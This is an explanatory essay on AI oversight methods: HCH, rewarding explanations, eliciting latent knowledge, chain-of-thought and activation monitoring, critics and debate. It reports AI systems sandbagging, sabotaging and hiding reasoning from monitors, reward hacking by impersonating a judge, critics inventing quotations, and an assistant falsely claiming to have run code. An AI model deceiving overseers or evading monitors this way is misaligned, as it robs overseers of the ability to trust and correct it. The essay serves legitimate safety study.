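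Dai accepted that gathering such information takes a lot of work, but pointed out that HCH has unlimited free labour to do it. He asked why shared aims and free labour together would not be enough, though he was sceptical of HCH for other reasons. Another commenter suggested that 90% or even 99% of the copies could work on coordination and checking, which no company could afford. Wentworth answered that the copies would have to do this work too, and that designing good checks seemed to him about as hard as aligning an AI.

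He added that copies of a person would keep that person's habits. People tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, often without meaning to. A copy who receives two answers may prefer the one that sounds more certain, so copies could pass the answers that omit the most furthest up the tree.

Good intentions can also cause trouble. *Epistemology of HCH* extends Joe Collman's argument about debate to HCH. A copy who cares a great deal about the world might answer a more important question than the one it received. For example, Hugh might ask about a price list and get advice on curing a disease. The advice could be valuable, but a copy waiting for the price could not finish its work.

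Experience with organisations is better evidence about communication than about HCH as a whole. No company can create a thousand extra employees for an hour, or go back to an earlier version of one of them and ask a different question. But an engineering firm can divide the work on a bridge among people who have each studied engineering for years, while weak HCH has to divide the years of study among copies of Hugh as well. Successful organisations therefore don't show that a group of beginners, however large, can replace an expert.

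### A year of study or a team of copies

Some supporters have conceded that a group of copies is different from a person with more time. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, described a business owner who can't write a good contract but could do as well as an expert after studying the relevant law for a year. He said that iterated amplification, Christiano's plan for training AI systems with the help of many copies, offered some hope of the same benefit. When a reader objected that amplification adds people rather than time, Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely. He said the hope was that a team of perhaps 2^100 copies of the owner could draft the contract at least as well as the expert.

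Christiano was also cautious, writing that one can think of HCH as a human thinking for a long time if everything goes well, but that nobody knows whether it will. He added that people who imagine someone thinking for 10,000 years usually assume this person will keep the right aims, whereas with a tree of copies, somebody has to show that the group as a whole still pursues what its members want.

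Shah was hopeful because the copies don't need to reproduce a long line of thought. The argument for safety needs only a large team of non-experts who together are as capable as an expert, even if they work differently. Oversight also doesn't require the copies to solve every problem. They only have to divide up the question "How good is the AI's proposed action?", which may be easier to divide than the work of finding the action. In the contract example, seven copies could judge a document that would have taken any one of them far longer to write.

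This helps most when the merits of an action are visible in the action itself, and less when the agent has relied on methods of its own. One critic imagined an AI that proves theorems the way the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did, through intuitions he often couldn't explain. To know everything such an AI knows, the copies might have to work out how it thinks and then reproduce that thinking. Christiano had assumed that copies could keep up with an agent if they had a fixed multiple of its computation. The critic thought the computation they needed could grow much faster than that. For an agent that uses a million steps, ten times as much computation is 10 million steps, but the copies would need a trillion if the requirement grew with the square of the agent's work.

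## Finding out what the agent was thinking

An overseer with more time and more copies may still lack a fact that the agent used. The overseer can ask the agent to explain itself, or try to recover the fact from the agent's written reasoning and internal activity. Asking for an explanation is the obvious first step, because developers can reward an agent for good explanations just as they reward it for good actions.

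### Paying the agent to explain itself

In Christiano's painting example, agent A receives a request *x* and produces a painting *y*. Christiano considered having A also produce an explanation *z*, and training it to maximise

B(*x*, *y*, *z*) + λ·Info(*x*, *y*, *z*).

B(*x*, *y*, *z*) is the rating the overseer gives the painting after reading the explanation. Info(*x*, *y*, *z*) measures how much the overseer learns from the explanation, and λ sets how much this counts.

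Suppose the overseer, B, gives a score of 1 to an original painting and 0.4 to one that B knows was copied, because even a copy can be well painted. A has three options.

| What A does | B | Info | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paints something original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies a picture and discloses it | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 + λ |
| Copies a picture and conceals it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If λ is 0.3, disclosed copying earns 0.7, while original work and concealed copying both earn 1. The reward gives A no reason to prefer original work to concealed copying, and copying is easier. If λ is 0.8, disclosed copying earns 1.2, more than either alternative, so A copies pictures in order to disclose the copying. If λ is exactly 0.6, all three options earn 1.

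No other value of λ works. A prefers disclosing a copy to concealing it only if 0.4 + λ is more than 1, and prefers original work to disclosed copying only if 0.4 + λ is less than 1. These conditions can't both hold, because an original and a well-concealed copy look the same to B and therefore get the same total. Rating disclosed copies at 0.1 instead of 0.4 only moves the threshold for λ from 0.6 to 0.9.

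Christiano also suggested splitting the training signal. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers by following a gradient, the set of small changes calculated to raise the reward. The gradient from the rating would adjust only how A chooses the painting, and the gradient from Info would adjust only how A writes the explanation. The part that explains is then rewarded for disclosing every copy, whatever this does to the rating. The part that paints receives an average reward of 0.4 for a copy and 1 for an original, so it paints originals.

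This solves the example as long as the explaining part can detect when the painting part has copied. But the painting part would earn 1 instead of 0.4 for any copy that the explaining part missed, so training could favour ways of painting that are hard to explain. The two parts would probably also share much of one neural network, which makes it hard to keep their gradients separate.

### Explanations that the overseer can use again

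In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposed changing the order so that the overseer, B, rates the painting before reading its explanation, but remembers all of A's earlier explanations. Info rewards only what B could not have worked out from those explanations and its own knowledge.

Suppose λ is 0.3 and A discovers a new way to copy. B doesn't recognise it and gives the painting 1, and A's explanation then earns another 0.3. That total of 1.3 is more than A would get by concealing the copy. The next time A uses the same trick, B recognises it and gives the painting 0.4, and the explanation earns nothing because B has heard it before. Original work still earns 1, so A has no reason to use the trick again. Each painting is a separate episode in training, so A also has no reason to hold back an explanation now to protect its rewards later.

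The scheme resembles the bounties software companies pay for reports of security flaws. It depends on each explanation being useful beyond the case it describes. If A says only "I copied picture 4,812,007", B learns to watch for one picture out of ten million. But if A explains how it changes colours and figures to disguise a borrowed composition, B can look for that method in other paintings, and might also examine a record of A's calculations for signs that appear whenever A uses it.

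Saunders noted that this makes explanations harder to train, because each kind gets a high reward only once. An agent may also be able to carry out a deceptive action before it can explain the action well, and nobody could detect the problem until then. If no explanation of an action would help B recognise similar ones, the method doesn't help at all. The agent also gets the highest reward for bad actions that B has never seen. That is acceptable for paintings, but in other work a single new kind of bad action could do serious damage.

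### Knowing every relevant fact the agent knows

An informative explanation can still leave something out, so Christiano wanted a stricter standard, which he called ascription universality. Ascribing a belief to a program means treating it as knowing something, as when people say a chess program knows a move will lose. An overseer meets the standard for a program if learning the program's beliefs, under any reasonable way of ascribing them, wouldn't change the overseer's answers. A universal overseer meets it for every program up to some size.

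In the bridge example, Hugh fails this test, because hearing about the crack that Arthur saw would change his rating of the crossing. To pass it in general, he would also have to know whatever Arthur had learned in training.

The standard is also hard to test. In an online discussion, a reader worried about a program that gives true answers only when the overseer can check them. The overseer couldn't use the evidence to tell that program from one that always gives true answers. Christiano replied that such a program is probably not catastrophic unless it also works to push the system off course.

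### What the agent knows and what a person would believe

The reader's worry is central to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, studied this problem using the example of a diamond in a guarded room. One AI model, the predictor, forecasts what the room's security camera will show. Another model, the reporter, uses the predictor's activations (the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input) to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

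The reporter learns from questions that people have already answered. Developers hope it will become a direct translator, which reports the information the predictor has. But it could become a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the camera would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there, the translator will answer "No" when asked whether the diamond is there, and the simulator will answer "Yes".

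Both reporters give the same answers wherever people can judge the case correctly, and only those cases have reliable answers to train on. Training therefore doesn't directly favor the translator, and it may produce the simulator if imitating a person's beliefs takes less computation. Similarly, an agent that learns to write explanations people approve of might give the reasons a reader would expect, even if its real reasons were different.

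In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to train a direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. The organisers looked for a counterexample to each approach, meaning a conceivable case in which it would still produce a bad reporter.

Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's activations change. The human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or the camera has been hacked, because the footage is identical. But a bad reporter could use the activations as random numbers to pick a different story each time from all those that fit the footage. Its answers would vary a lot without being any more truthful.

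In another group of proposals, the reporter earns a reward if its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A bad reporter could pass information to that AI in code, through its choice of words. Developers could try to prevent this by allowing only short, fixed answers, but the reporter might then hide the code in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon or whether someone has tampered with the camera.

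One prize-winning idea used the fact that the world usually changes gradually. Suppose a thief repeatedly tries to put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The first attempt takes a second, the next takes half a second, and so on, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two video frames. A direct translator would give nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator would switch from saying that the diamond was gone to saying that it was safe. Developers could penalise such jumps. However, a direct translator's answers would also jump if the predictor stored its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.

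These counterexamples show how a method might fail, and several of them depend on pessimistic assumptions about what a neural network could learn. They are not evidence that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. Alignment Research Center expected that in practice, one of the proposed methods would translate directly in some cases and imitate people in others. But a developer who tests a reporter only on questions people can answer can't tell in which cases it translates and in which it imitates.

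### Reading the chain of thought

Without a general solution, overseers can use the model's chain of thought, which is the text it writes while reasoning before it answers or acts. This text is an easier source of evidence, and in chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI model reads it for signs of misbehaviour.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites studies in which monitors that read an agent's reasoning caught reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) that its actions alone didn't reveal. It also cites findings that chains of thought often leave out what determined the answer, that some give misleading justifications, and that monitors become less reliable when agents know someone is watching.

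A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a research plan from an organisation that builds tools for understanding AI models, includes a partial test of faithfulness. Suppose a model reasons about a loan application and recommends approval. An assistant writes several plausible chains of thought that lead to refusal, and the researchers have the model continue from each one. If it still recommends approval more than half the time, its written reasoning was probably not "load-bearing", Transluce's term for reasoning that affects the decision.

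Passing the test would not show that the written reasoning was complete. A model could base its answer on both the income figures it wrote about and the applicant's name, which it never mentioned. Changing the written reasoning would then change the answer, but a reader would not learn that the name also mattered.

Some written reasoning comes too late to affect the answer. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two small models to announce their current best answer whenever it changed. On competition mathematics problems, the researchers sometimes forced a model to continue after it was ready to stop. Qwen3-8B never changed its answer when it did continue, and the other model changed its answer 16% of the time.

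These announcements also let a monitor step in. In a game where an agent had to reach objects without entering dangerous squares, Cui and colleagues used a simple program to check each move the agent considered. If the agent settled on an unsafe move, the program could substitute the last safe move the agent had announced. The success rate rose from 46% to 96%. The game had clear rules that a program could check almost perfectly, which is rarely true of an agent's work. Language models acting as monitors had difficulty recognising the unsafe moves.

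### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Evidence available in March 2026 gave some reason to think that models couldn't hide their reasoning even if they tried. OpenAI tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the models mostly failed to follow these instructions. A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning will probably also struggle to conceal a plan.

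OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, were less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra succeeds in controlling its chain of thought 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%, when their outputs are equally long. It also reports that when testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the misbehaviour.

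Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. In those tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected by OpenAI's internal monitors. Without such instructions, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

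That comparison is reassuring about Astra's behaviour only if the monitors are about equally good at noticing misbehaviour in both models. If Astra reveals less, some of the fall in flags could be because the monitors missed more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better behaved, so missed misbehaviour is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding from a milder test that telling Astra about a monitor, without instructing it to write less, can make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. This could be an attempt to hide something or a habit of writing more briefly for an audience, but either way the overseer would have less to read.

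OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in a code inside ordinary text, so it suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A long calculation may require the model to write down intermediate steps, which a monitor can read. This protection weakens as models learn to do more reasoning before writing anything. The Stack quotes OpenAI's Tomek Korbak as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

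Astra's design adds to the concern because it lets the model do more of its work without producing text that people can read. Astra uses a looped transformer, a neural network that can pass its activations through the same layers several times before it produces the next piece of text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

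### Why developers hide the reasoning from graders

Lowering a model's reward when a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its chain of thought discourages cheating, but it also discourages writing about cheating.

Suppose a coding agent earns 0.7 for an honest attempt at a difficult task and 1 for rigging the tests, and a monitor deducts 0.5 whenever the agent's reasoning mentions rigging them. Cheating openly now earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt does, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. If the agent happens to try that during training, the reward will reinforce it. The monitor will raise fewer alarms whether the agent has stopped cheating or has only stopped mentioning it, so the developers can't tell from the alarms which has happened.

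This problem has the same cause as the one in the painting example, where B gave an original and a concealed copy the same rating. The title of a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues refers to this danger as the risk of "promoting obfuscation". Obfuscation here means that the agent makes its reasoning harder to understand while continuing to misbehave.

Developers can reduce this pressure by hiding the chain of thought from the graders that set the reward. A grader then sees the finished program and perhaps the commands the agent ran, but not the agent's reasoning. The agent gains nothing directly by making that reasoning look innocent, and a separate monitor can still read it for signs of trouble.

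Hiding the reasoning from the grader has a considerable drawback, because the grader no longer knows what the agent knew. It may reward answers that the agent had worked out were wrong, like those Claude Opus 4.8 submitted in training. Developers who hide the reasoning to keep it trustworthy therefore give up some of the information Christiano wanted overseers to have.

Hiding the reasoning also doesn't remove all the pressure. The same model writes the chain of thought and the final answer, so if training teaches it to make answers look good, the habit may spread to the reasoning. Developers can also create pressure themselves if they change the training and start again each time the monitor raises an alarm, and stop once the alarms stop. They may then keep a model that has learned to leave whatever triggers the alarm out of its reasoning.

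Developers can use what the monitor finds in ways that put less pressure on the model. If an agent's reasoning shows that it found a way to rig a test, they can fix the test, which removes the reward for rigging it whether or not the agent mentions doing so. They can also use a detector to choose which cases people examine. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which a lie detector sends suspicious answers to expensive, trusted reviewers. Undetected deception fell from 34% with a model of one billion parameters to 14% with one of 405 billion. The reviewers' judgement sets the reward for the answers they see, so a false alarm doesn't automatically punish an honest answer. But a model can still gain by deceiving in ways the detector misses, and 14% is a lot for a method meant to catch deception.

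### Reading internal activations

If a reason affects a model's behaviour, it must also affect the model's calculations, even if the model doesn't write it down. Researchers therefore try to read the model's activations directly. This is difficult because a model produces a huge number of activations, none of them labelled.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian records how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages the effect of the activations on the model's later outputs across many contexts, according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). This identifies concepts the model is ready to put into words, even if it hasn't done so yet.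 The researchers call this set of concepts the J-space.

This could help an overseer who suspects that a model noticed something without mentioning it. For example, if a coding agent has recognised that a test is faulty, the concept might show up in the J-space while its chain of thought is only about the code. The method would be especially useful for models like Astra that write down less of their reasoning.

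The comparison with the brain also suggests a limit to what the lens can show. According to global workspace theory, people can report and reason about only a small part of their brain's activity, and the rest is automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of the unconscious activity that adjusts a reader's posture. If language models have a similar division, the lens reads the part that a model could report. It might never show knowledge that the model uses automatically, like an experienced doctor's sense that something is wrong with a patient.

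Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists known for their work on global workspace theory, reviewed the findings before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that Anthropic's researchers were still changing their report at the time, partly in response to the two reviewers' questions. Outside review of this kind is valuable, but this one mainly concerned the comparison with human consciousness. An overseer would also need to know how often the lens misses a relevant thought, especially in a model that has learned to avoid detection.

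Other methods translate activations into ordinary language. Anthropic describes activation oracles, language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, researchers trained a model to play the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without stating it, and the oracle could extract the word from the model's activations. But such oracles are prone to confabulation, giving plausible answers that the activations don't support.

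An overseer can more easily check an answer that depends on a short list of concepts. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a two-part system for the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each token (a word or piece of a word), an encoder takes the model's activations and keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 concepts. A decoder then uses only those concepts to answer a question, such as whether the model thinks the user is a woman. The encoder isn't given the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

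The researchers trained both parts on ordinary web pages. They cut each passage into three pieces of 16 tokens and had the model read the first two. The encoder turned the activations from the middle piece into concepts, and the decoder used the concepts to predict the last piece. Training minimised

−Σ log *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁, E(*a*)),

where *s*ₜ is token number *t* of the last piece and E(*a*) is the list of concepts from the activations *a*. The sum is smaller when the decoder gives a higher probability to the text that actually came next. Nobody had to label what the activations meant, because the web page supplied the correct answer. The researchers later trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumed about its users.

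In one case, the model refused a harmful request, and its stated reason was concern for the user's safety, while the decoder's output gave legal liability as the reason. The researchers checked the list of active concepts and found some related to liability. This suggests liability played a part in the refusal, but a concept can be active without affecting what the model does, and Huang and colleagues call such uses of the decoder speculative.

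The concepts can also be hard to interpret. When the model assumed that a user was a man, the relevant concepts included two that automatic labelling described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person would have to guess that these stood for something broader. Limiting the list to 16 concepts didn't significantly harm the decoder's answers about users, but it worsened performance on some more complex tasks, probably because it left out too much.

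### Assistants that learn to answer questions about a model

Huang and colleagues work at Transluce, which now wants to train much larger assistants for overseers. In the talk *Oversight Foundation Models*, Transluce researcher Steinhardt (2026) says such an assistant should answer, for example, whether a model has an objective it would deny if asked, and when it sandbags (deliberately performs below its ability).

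Transluce plans to turn each question into an experiment that a computer can run. To look for sandbagging, a program generates 20 coding tasks of some type and gives each one to the model twice, once with and once without a label marking it as a safety evaluation. An AI judge scores the answers from 0 to 10. If the average score is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program records that the model sandbagged on this type of task.

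The assistant learns from many such programs. Each training example contains a program and its results, and the assistant predicts each result from whatever comes before it. Depending on the order of the results, it can learn to reason backwards. If an example shows that the gap was more than 1.5 points before naming the type of task, the assistant has to work out which tasks make the model sandbag. An overseer can later give it the same program and result, ask for the type of task, and run the program to check the answer.

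Transluce aims for about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, for a total of a billion examples and roughly a trillion tokens. It plans to start with about 10,000 examples and small models, and to expand only if the assistants improve as it predicted. In September 2026 Steinhardt announced first results with assistants of up to 1.1 trillion parameters, and measurements of how performance on difficult tasks improves with scale.

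This approach avoids part of the problem with the diamond, because the training answers come from experiments on the model and don't depend on what a person believes. Transluce argues that such data can never be wrong, since the program did produce the recorded result. But the program may not test what the overseer wanted to know, and someone still has to judge whether it does. For example, a model that recognises evaluations without the label would sandbag on both versions of each task, and the program would find no gap between them.

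*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (code hosted by Transluce) describes an assistant that has been tested on several kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers gave the language model Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the observer, which answers questions about the same model in its usual role as the assistant. Both roles use the same internal numbers, so the observer has access to the calculations behind the assistant's answer. In one conversation, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer correctly reported that the assistant had not run anything.

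In the first of two training stages, the observer learned to predict what the assistant would do and to explain what it had done. For predictions, the researchers sampled five of the assistant's answers to each request, and another AI model used them to write questions with known answers. For explanations, the researchers secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to identify the trait from the conversation.

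In the second stage, the observer learned to reason before answering. Some questions asked how likely the assistant was to show a behaviour if someone changed the request in a particular way. The researchers measured this probability, *q*, by running the assistant repeatedly, and scored the observer's estimate, *p*, by the squared error (*p* − *q*)². If the assistant showed the behaviour in 70% of runs, an estimate of 0.9 had an error of 0.04 and an estimate of 0.7 had none. The observer therefore did best by giving its honest estimate, including its uncertainty.

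The researchers tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour that were not in its training data, including flattery, lying under pressure and reward hacking. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Who answers the overseer's question | Average AUROC |
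|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant, after similar training but without a separate role | 0.877 |
| The assistant, after general training in honesty | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| An activation oracle | 0.796 |
| The original assistant, when asked directly | 0.776 |

Access to the assistant's calculations seems to explain much of the observer's advantage. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The training also unexpectedly improved the assistant's own answers to direct questions, from 0.776 to 0.892, although the researchers couldn't establish why.

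A detector with an AUROC of 0.907 would still raise many false alarms if misbehaviour were rare. A detector of roughly this quality might catch 90% of bad cases and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 conversations with 100 bad cases, it would flag 90 of the bad ones and 9,990 harmless ones. An overseer could use it to decide which conversations to review, but could not treat a flag as proof of misbehaviour.

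The evidence is also limited in ways that matter for more capable agents. The researchers tested one model with its written reasoning switched off, so the study doesn't compare the observer with chain-of-thought monitoring. The reward-hacking test had only 40 cases. When the observer reasoned before answering, it scored 0.823, about the same as an outside model reading the conversation. All the tests used questions with two possible answers, and none used a model deliberately given a hidden objective. The observer learned only from visible behaviour, so it may predict the assistant very well but be unable to report knowledge that never affects the assistant's outputs.

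Sharing one set of internal numbers could also be a weakness. If training gave the assistant a harmful aim, it might spread to the observer, just as the observer's training changed the assistant. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* therefore recommends against using the observer's reports to reward or penalise the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

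## Copies that criticise, argue or are questioned separately

An overseer can also use copies of the agent to check the agent. A copy of Arthur has the same training as Arthur and can read the same record. If Arthur omitted the former employee's message about the backups from his summary of the storage contract, the copy could find the message and tell Hugh. Whether it does depends on what Hugh rewards it for.

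### Critics

In the simplest arrangement, one copy proposes an action, and a second copy, the critic, earns a reward for each flaw that Hugh confirms. With the storage contract, the critic could point out that pages 412 and 588 together make the clinics pay for thefts that the storage company causes. Hugh could check this by reading two pages instead of 600.

A critic avoids the problem with rewarding an agent for explaining itself, because the critic doesn't share the agent's reward. In Christiano's painting example, a critic would lose nothing by exposing a copied picture. Suppose the painter earns 1 for an original or an undetected copy and 0.4 for an exposed copy, and the critic exposes a share *c* of all copies. Copying then earns 1 − 0.6*c* on average. If the critic exposes half of the copies, copying earns 0.7, so the painter does better with original work.

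The weak point is Hugh's confirmation, because the critic's reward depends on what he believes. The critic earns nothing for a real flaw that Hugh can't follow, but the full reward for an invented one that he accepts. Hugh also has to show the critic the painter's working, because the finished painting may not reveal the copying.

Two OpenAI studies tested model critics with human evaluators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues used a model to criticise summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues used one to criticise code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critiques helped people find flaws, though critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques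 but produced work that was harder to criticise. It isn't obvious which of these effects will be larger as models improve.

Elasky and colleagues then asked when a critic helps a judge that is weaker than the model it judges. A strong model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave its reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the model defending its own answer. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

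The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models, and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have approved. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also did less checking when they had a critique to read. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic. People can over-rely on AI advice in a similar way.

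Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a test Hugh could run before relying on a critic. He could give it contracts whose flaws he already knows, then see whether it finds more of them than he does alone and whether he still checks what it tells him. The test would take little work, because one critique gave nearly all the benefit. When the two sides then exchanged rebuttals, the judge's verdict stayed the same in at least 94% of cases.

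### Training a critic against the agent

Elasky and colleagues didn't use the verdicts to train anything. A critic trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to persuade the judge instead of learning to find what is wrong with the work. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with the same model also acting as critic and a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver earned *r*, the share of votes that favoured the solution, and the critic earned 1 − *r*.

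Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, the share of correct answers peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers, which developers won't have for the tasks where they most need oversight, gave 77.3%. The stability matters more than the small two-point gain, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when the decline begins and so can't stop training in time.

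The critic behaved less well. It earned 1 − *r* even when the solution was right, so it gained by making good work look bad. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers penalised critiques that ran over a limit of 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it.

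Giving the solver a chance to reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics had not learned to bluff. Kenton and colleagues expect models trained with debate to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict what the models can do. A word limit is a crude restriction, since some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain. Mathematics is easier to judge than a contract, because the judge can sometimes work out the answer itself.

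### Debate and the single path

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model take turns defending opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2018 experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could recognise digits from a few pixels but couldn't see the image itself. One debater might claim that the image showed a 5 and the other a 6. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose between them after seeing four or six pixels.

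Debate is meant to let a judge settle a large question by examining one small part of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater, here called Alice, writes a long program, and the other, Bob, says one function gives a wrong result for a certain input. Alice defends the function step by step. Bob replies that one step relies on a software library that doesn't behave as she claims. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob answers that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number in a minute, without understanding the program.

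Barnes compared debate with HCH in her interview with Filan. In HCH, copies answer every question in the tree, whereas in a debate the opponent follows a single path in search of a flaw. The ten-level tree that cousin_it described needs 1.1 billion people, but a debate over the same tree examines only ten questions, one at each level. If the opponent chose the path and the claim at its end is still sound, the judge has reason to trust the whole tree.

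That conclusion holds only if the opponent wanted to find a flaw and was able to. Barnes stressed that the transcript of one debate is weak evidence by itself. The judge has to assume that Bob would have challenged any false claim, including the ones neither debater mentioned. Developers hope to make this assumption true by training the models on many debates, so that Bob loses if he leaves a lie unchallenged.

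A long calculation illustrates the mathematical case for debate. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a calculation with about a million steps, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must state what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point. If that statement is false, Bob tells the judge to look at the first half, and if it is true, the mistake must be in the second half. They divide the chosen half in the same way. After 20 rounds, a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

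The number of rounds grows very slowly with the length of the calculation. A computer with 100 bits of memory can run for at most 2^100 steps before it repeats itself, and 100 rounds of halving reduce that to one step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate with an efficient judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes.

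The proof assumes that one debater argues for the correct answer. Guan and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted. If both debaters defend false answers, or if Bob deliberately overlooks Alice's lie, the judge will check a step that happens to be sound and learn nothing. The proof also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the mistake.

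Another problem with debates in ordinary prose is that a debater can answer a criticism by pretending it meant something else or by accusing her opponent of a mistake. A judge who knows no physics can't tell which accusation to pursue. Barnes and her colleagues let a debater choose the next point to examine in return for a small deduction from her score. A debater who knows where her opponent's mistake is will earn the points back by exposing it, while one who is only trying to distract the judge will keep losing points.

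### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob may know that Alice's argument is wrong without knowing where. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, suppose *N* is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that *N* is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that *N* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *N* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test, so they know that at least one claim is false, but neither knows which. If Bob picks a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

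In this case Bob could present the fast test as his own argument, but a shortcut like this won't always exist. If an argument has ten levels, with ten claims at each step and a single false claim at the bottom, Bob has a one in 10 billion chance of reaching the false claim by guessing. If he misses it, the judge sees a long argument in which every claim examined was true, just as in a sound argument. The judge must then either accept obfuscated arguments or reject many sound ones.

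Barnes's team found the problem in debates between people, where debaters who knew physics argued in front of judges who knew very little about it. A dishonest debater could make a series of confusing claims, and the honest one could be sure that some claim was wrong but unable to say which. Barnes cautioned that the team had not firmly shown how often this works, but she thought it made debate considerably less powerful than they had hoped.

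In prover-estimator debate, the reply from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward proportional to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses the same amount if she is wrong. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimate as the standard.

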